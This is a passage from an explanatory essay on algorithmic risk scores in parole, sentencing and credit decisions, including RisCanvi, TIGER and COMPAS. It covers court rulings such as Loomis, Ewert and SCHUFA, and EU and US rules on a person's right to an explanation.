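All 78 formulas agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random gave the same answer about a random person 91 per cent of the time, and most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. This is reassuring, and better than earlier studies of other data had suggested. But the weights varied widely between formulas. Even when every formula rates a man high-risk, the explanation for his rating depends on which formula is used, since one might rest mainly on his schooling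 and another on his age at his first offence.

For the remaining 30 per cent or so, the rating depends on which formula the prison happened to adopt. Ashwin Singh told idw that it would be hard to justify giving someone a higher score only because chance had picked one of several equally good models. He and Carlos Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any formula produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table shows how this worked on the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy among reoffenders and accuracy among everyone else.

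| | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly flagged, among non-reoffenders | Missed, among reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single simple formula, on average | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 simple formulas | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

An outside audit recommended that Catalonia replace RisCanvi with CatBoost, whose output no prisoner could trace by hand. The second and third rows show that the added complexity would barely improve accuracy.

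The last two rows differ mainly in whom the mistakes harm. By a rough calculation, taking the lowest score would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people in this group than an average single formula, but would miss about 75 more reoffenders. A government that adopts this policy accepts one more missed reoffender for every two or three people it avoids wrongly flagging. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety, but point out that the current system misses far more reoffenders than their policy would.

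They also attribute part of the policy's success to a gap in the training data. The data include people released between 2015 and 2018 only if they reoffended, because nobody could yet be sure that the others would stay out of prison for five years. As a result, reoffenders made up about 55 per cent of the training cases but only 29 per cent of the people in the test. Any prison service that trained a new model would face a similar gap, but the policy might be less successful where the labels were complete.

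The proposal needs a limit on which formulas count. Adding a formula can lower but never raise a person's lowest score, so a wide enough search could probably find a low score for nearly everyone. Singh and Castillo set a tight limit on accuracy, which is sensible, though other limits would be defensible too. The policy also suits decisions about punishment but not decisions about help. When Louisiana used TIGER to decide who got counselling, giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt with a lower score would have kept some of them from getting it.

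### Scores and unaided judgement

Without scores, decisions depend more on who makes them. Louisiana assigns parole board members to cases at random, and ProPublica found that two members had voted for parole only about 21 per cent of the time, while the chair had done so nearly twice as often. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the cases they heard, but a prisoner's chances seem to have depended partly on which members heard the case. A formula gives two people with the same record the same score, whatever the day or panel. Rhett Covington, a Louisiana corrections official and former parole officer, told LSU that before TIGER, officers had only their experience to go on, along with the biases it brought.

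The evidence on accuracy favours risk scores over human judgement, by a margin that depends on the comparison. Dressel and Farid, whose two-feature formula nearly matched COMPAS, also gave online workers short descriptions of the Broward defendants. Individual workers were right about 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent, while the majority view of 20 workers was right 67 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues later repeated the experiment, and Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität* describes the result as only a limited replication. The workers were about as accurate as COMPAS when they had just five facts about each person. The algorithms did better when the workers had more information to weigh and were not told after each case whether they had been right, conditions closer to those in a real court.

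In 2017 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used bail records from New York City to compare a trained model with the judges who decided the cases, rather than with online workers. They calculated that the model could have cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to a quarter without jailing more people. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what defendants whom judges had jailed would have done if released. The result also may not apply to parole, because parole boards see much more of a person than a bail judge does in a few minutes.

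None of this supports using a score alone. Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012) reproduces the announcement of a review in the medical journal BMJ that covered 73 samples and 24,827 people. The tools were good at identifying people at low risk, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence didn't justify making the tools the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release. Under Louisiana's law, a low score isn't enough to secure release, but a moderate score is enough to refuse it, even though the tools are weakest in the higher ratings. More recent research cited by Singh and Castillo suggests that forecasts are most accurate when trained staff follow a structured method and can overrule the model. That research also finds that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk, which is a reason to give them a score to start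 from.

Claims of accuracy also need explaining before anyone can weigh them. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan planned to begin testing a new prisoner classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The state developed it with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit. The system helps set a man's security level, which affects how freely he can move and which classes he can attend, but it doesn't decide on release. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately. They haven't explained how they arrived at the figure. If the present system is right 60 per cent of the time, a 30 per cent improvement could mean that the new one is right 78 per cent of the time, or that it makes 30 per cent fewer errors and is right 72 per cent of the time.

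Unlike a TIGER score, a prisoner's level in Michigan may change with his recent conduct, because the state's reviews will draw on data that staff update continually. The state had not announced which facts the system would use or whether staff could override it. The men in the pilot will need to know both to contest a classification.

### What a board member can do with a number

A board member who reads "moderate risk" on a file has to combine it with everything else there, and may count the same fact twice. Allen's two revoked paroles had already raised his score, so a member who read the score and then marked him down for the revocations would have counted them twice. His classes were not in the score, so they should have been counted in full. A member needs a list of the score's features to make this distinction, and needs their weights to make it well. The rating "moderate" also doesn't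 show whether a man was just above the boundary or close to a high rating.

Judging how far the remaining facts should change the estimated risk is harder. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people with Allen's score reoffend, which makes the odds 2 to 3, and that a prison record like his is twice as common among those who don't reoffend as among those who do. The odds then halve to 1 to 3, and his chance of reoffending falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Nobody at his hearing could have supplied that ratio. The corrections department could estimate it by recording classes and wardens' opinions and checking them against later offences. Until then, the member has to guess, and another member may guess differently.

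Board members also have reason to follow the score because they fear blame. If they release a man rated high-risk and he commits a murder, people will ask why they ignored the rating, but nobody will know if they keep in prison a man who would not have reoffended. An analyst at the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, told ProPublica that fear of a public backlash was one reason boards in many states had become more cautious. Some Louisiana members had refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. But Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished.

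A person's reason can be as decisive as a score, but it at least gives the prisoner something to answer. ProPublica describes a case in which four of five parole board members voted to release Ray Soileau, who was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police. His mother, who was ill and had one leg, had asked for his release so that he could look after her. The fifth member, Carolyn Stapleton, voted against release because she thought he was a danger to his family, and her vote kept him in prison. He may think she was wrong, but he knows what worried her, and at his next hearing he could offer to live somewhere else or show that he was taking his medication.

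In Catalonia, evaluation teams can supply reasons of this kind when they lower a RisCanvi rating, because they must justify the change. But Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors have still quoted the original high score in parole proceedings as grounds for opposing release. A judge in such a case has the team's reasons for thinking the prisoner safer than his score suggests, and can question the team about them. For the original score, the judge can question only the formula, which already took account of the prisoner's record but not of what the team had seen.

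## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Courts and legislatures in several countries have had to decide whether a person can demand reasons for a score, and from whom. Some rules require an explanation of how the score was produced, while others require someone to justify using it.

### Why the law asks for reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four main benefits to legal systems of making judges and officials give reasons. An official who has to write reasons tends to work more carefully and to avoid decisions she couldn't defend. The person affected can use the reasons to prepare an appeal. Giving reasons also treats that person as someone who can understand and criticise a decision. Finally, it strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a ruling more readily when they know its grounds,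 and those grounds guide later cases. The law sometimes does without reasons, as with juries, whose members have to persuade one another but don't have to explain their verdict.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations generated for an AI system's output provide little of this. A classifier doesn't work more carefully because someone will later read an explanation. The usual explanation methods produce only clues, which most people would need an expert to interpret. The researchers also question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. They think such explanations are good at getting people to accept a decision, which is dangerous when the decision is bad. Research they cite found that people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

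This is convincing about the machine, but the law imposes its duties on people and companies. A lender that has to tell applicants their postcode counted against them has a good reason to stop using postcodes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence designers this way. They expect the effect to be small but have no evidence of its size. An incomplete explanation can also support an appeal. The woman a system flagged because of her pets' prescriptions only needed to know which prescriptions had counted.

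European consumer groups argue the opposite in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). They say that people who can't see how a system reached a decision can't tell whether it is justified, detect discrimination or challenge an unfair result. They want the EU to link explanations to enforcement and redress.

### Sentencing with a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It also contained a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history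 and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, partly because the company's secrecy prevented him from checking the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he had seen the same report as the judge, so he could check the 21 answers printed on it, such as his 12 arrests, and argue that other facts made the score wrong. This answers only part of his complaint, because checking the answers wouldn't show him how much each one counted.

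Secrecy also made the formula harder to defend. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a person's sex, and neither could check. The court still approved taking sex into account, reasoning that it makes predictions more accurate.

The court did limit how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

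Wisconsin therefore requires the judge to justify the sentence with reasons that would be sufficient without the score, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the score itself. This rule protects defendants if judges follow it, but it gives the score an odd role, since the score may influence a judge who must be able to defend the sentence without mentioning it. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this role by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

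That distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but the shoppers who chose stockings by position were also sure that position had made no difference. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. They would then have had to justify both the sentence and their use of the score. They might have found this difficult, since she recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

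### Tools that nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

By law, Canada's prison service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about a prisoner is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the service had broken this duty. It had long known of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, but it kept using them without checking, even though research was feasible. The majority also rejected the assumption that a prison service treats everyone fairly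 by treating everyone the same, which is a common argument for using a formula.

The other two judges read the duty as a rule about record-keeping. They thought the service only had to record Ewert's test scores correctly, and that he would have to use other procedures to challenge how it made decisions. Under this reading, a correctly recorded score would satisfy this part of the law even if the test didn't work.

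Ewert won without proving that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The trial judge had no evidence establishing this, and all nine Supreme Court judges rejected his constitutional claims. He did establish that the prison service must justify using the tools on a particular group, though it doesn't have to explain how any prisoner got his score. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), a plain-language summary, describes the service's duty as showing that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judgment is slightly less demanding, since it requires reasonable steps and not every possible one. The court's only remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law.

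### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives individuals more direct rights. Article 22 lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

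These rights apply only when someone has made a decision, and a company that only sells scores can say that it makes none. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

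In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost every loan applicant whose score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also makes such scoring illegal unless an exception applies.

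The court didn't specify how often a lender must follow the score before the score counts as a decision. A bank whose staff regularly approved people with low scores might fall outside the ruling. Under Louisiana's parole rule, a TIGER score would more clearly count as a decision, since a moderate score is enough to prevent release. But the GDPR doesn't apply there, and even in the EU a separate directive covers personal data used in criminal justice.

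### What the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that handled her case, the information she received made her credit look very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

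In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means the law requires a faithful explanation. If a different calculation led to CK being refused, the firm can't satisfy the law with a plausible account of equal weighting, and has to explain how it actually reached the result.

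An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended showing her a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice held instead that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The firm must still explain the calculation, however complex, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

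A counterfactual can leave out a feature that mattered, so CK also needs to know which data the firm used. But she has no easy way to check what the firm tells her.

Under the court's ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that sees the formula could also check whether the simple explanation matches it. Neither Loomis nor the judge who sentenced him had a comparable option.

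Both judgments concern explanation. Tajouri and colleagues point out that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require justification. That is true of individual results, but the GDPR requires companies to justify processing people's data at all. They need a legal basis and must be able to show that they process the data fairly and keep them accurate. For scores used in deciding on contracts, German law also requires the data to be demonstrably relevant, by a scientifically recognised method, to the behaviour the score predicts. The data can't consist only of addresses. The German court in the SCHUFA case seriously doubted whether this provision was compatible with the GDPR.

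### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that an official genuinely makes with advice from a system. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, covers some of them. According to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. These include many that assess creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

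The Article 86 right to an explanation is also limited to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide one, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*. Someone refused credit on the basis of a score like SCHUFA's would therefore normally use the GDPR instead. Article 86 requires an explanation from the organisation that used the system, not the one that built it. If "the main elements of the decision" include an official's own reasons, the organisation may also have to reveal part of its justification for the decision.

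It is not entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the changes postpone sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in question but keep any dates they don't specifically address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes without mentioning it, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether that argument is correct.

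### One refused loan under US and EU rules

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the lender's specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or tell her that she may ask for them, but it can't just say that her score was too low.

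In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act, so it doesn't depend on such guidance, and only Congress can repeal it.

Suppose a credit agency gives Maria a credit score of 460, and her bank refuses almost everyone who scores below 600. The invented figures below compare her with other applicants.

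| Factor | Maria's points | Average for applicants just above 600 | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 190 | 200 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 110 | 150 | 125 |
| Time in present job | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Income | 170 | 175 | 190 |
| Total | 460 | 605 | 635 |

The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender identify its main reasons for denying credit by finding the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below average. The lender can use the average for applicants who narrowly passed or the average for all applicants. Compared with those who narrowly passed, Maria lost the most points on payment history (70) and credit use (40). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on payment history (80) and time in her job (60). A notice that gave two reasons could therefore list different ones depending on the average used, and comply either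 way.

The notice can be very short. According to the commentary, the bank doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against Maria. It must disclose a factor that mattered even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The bank must therefore explain its decision but doesn't have to justify it, although the Act separately bans discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. Because the score came from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the bank to tell Maria her score and name the agency, so that she can check her file and dispute any errors.

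In the EU, Maria could ask the agency for an explanation, because the bank follows the agency's score almost automatically. The agency would have to tell her which data it used and explain, in terms she can follow, how it reached the score. It might say that a clean payment history earns 270 points, so she would have scored 610 and got the loan if she hadn't missed two payments. The US notice doesn't have to include this. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles her to an explanation from the bank if it assessed her creditworthiness automatically.

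Neither set of rules requires anyone to tell Maria why the bank chose 600 as its cut-off. Nor does either ensure that she gets an answer if she says she missed the two payments because she was in hospital. The US Act doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider. Under the GDPR, she can ask for a person to review the decision and can explain that she was in hospital, but that person could refuse her again and would have no express duty to say why her explanation made no difference.
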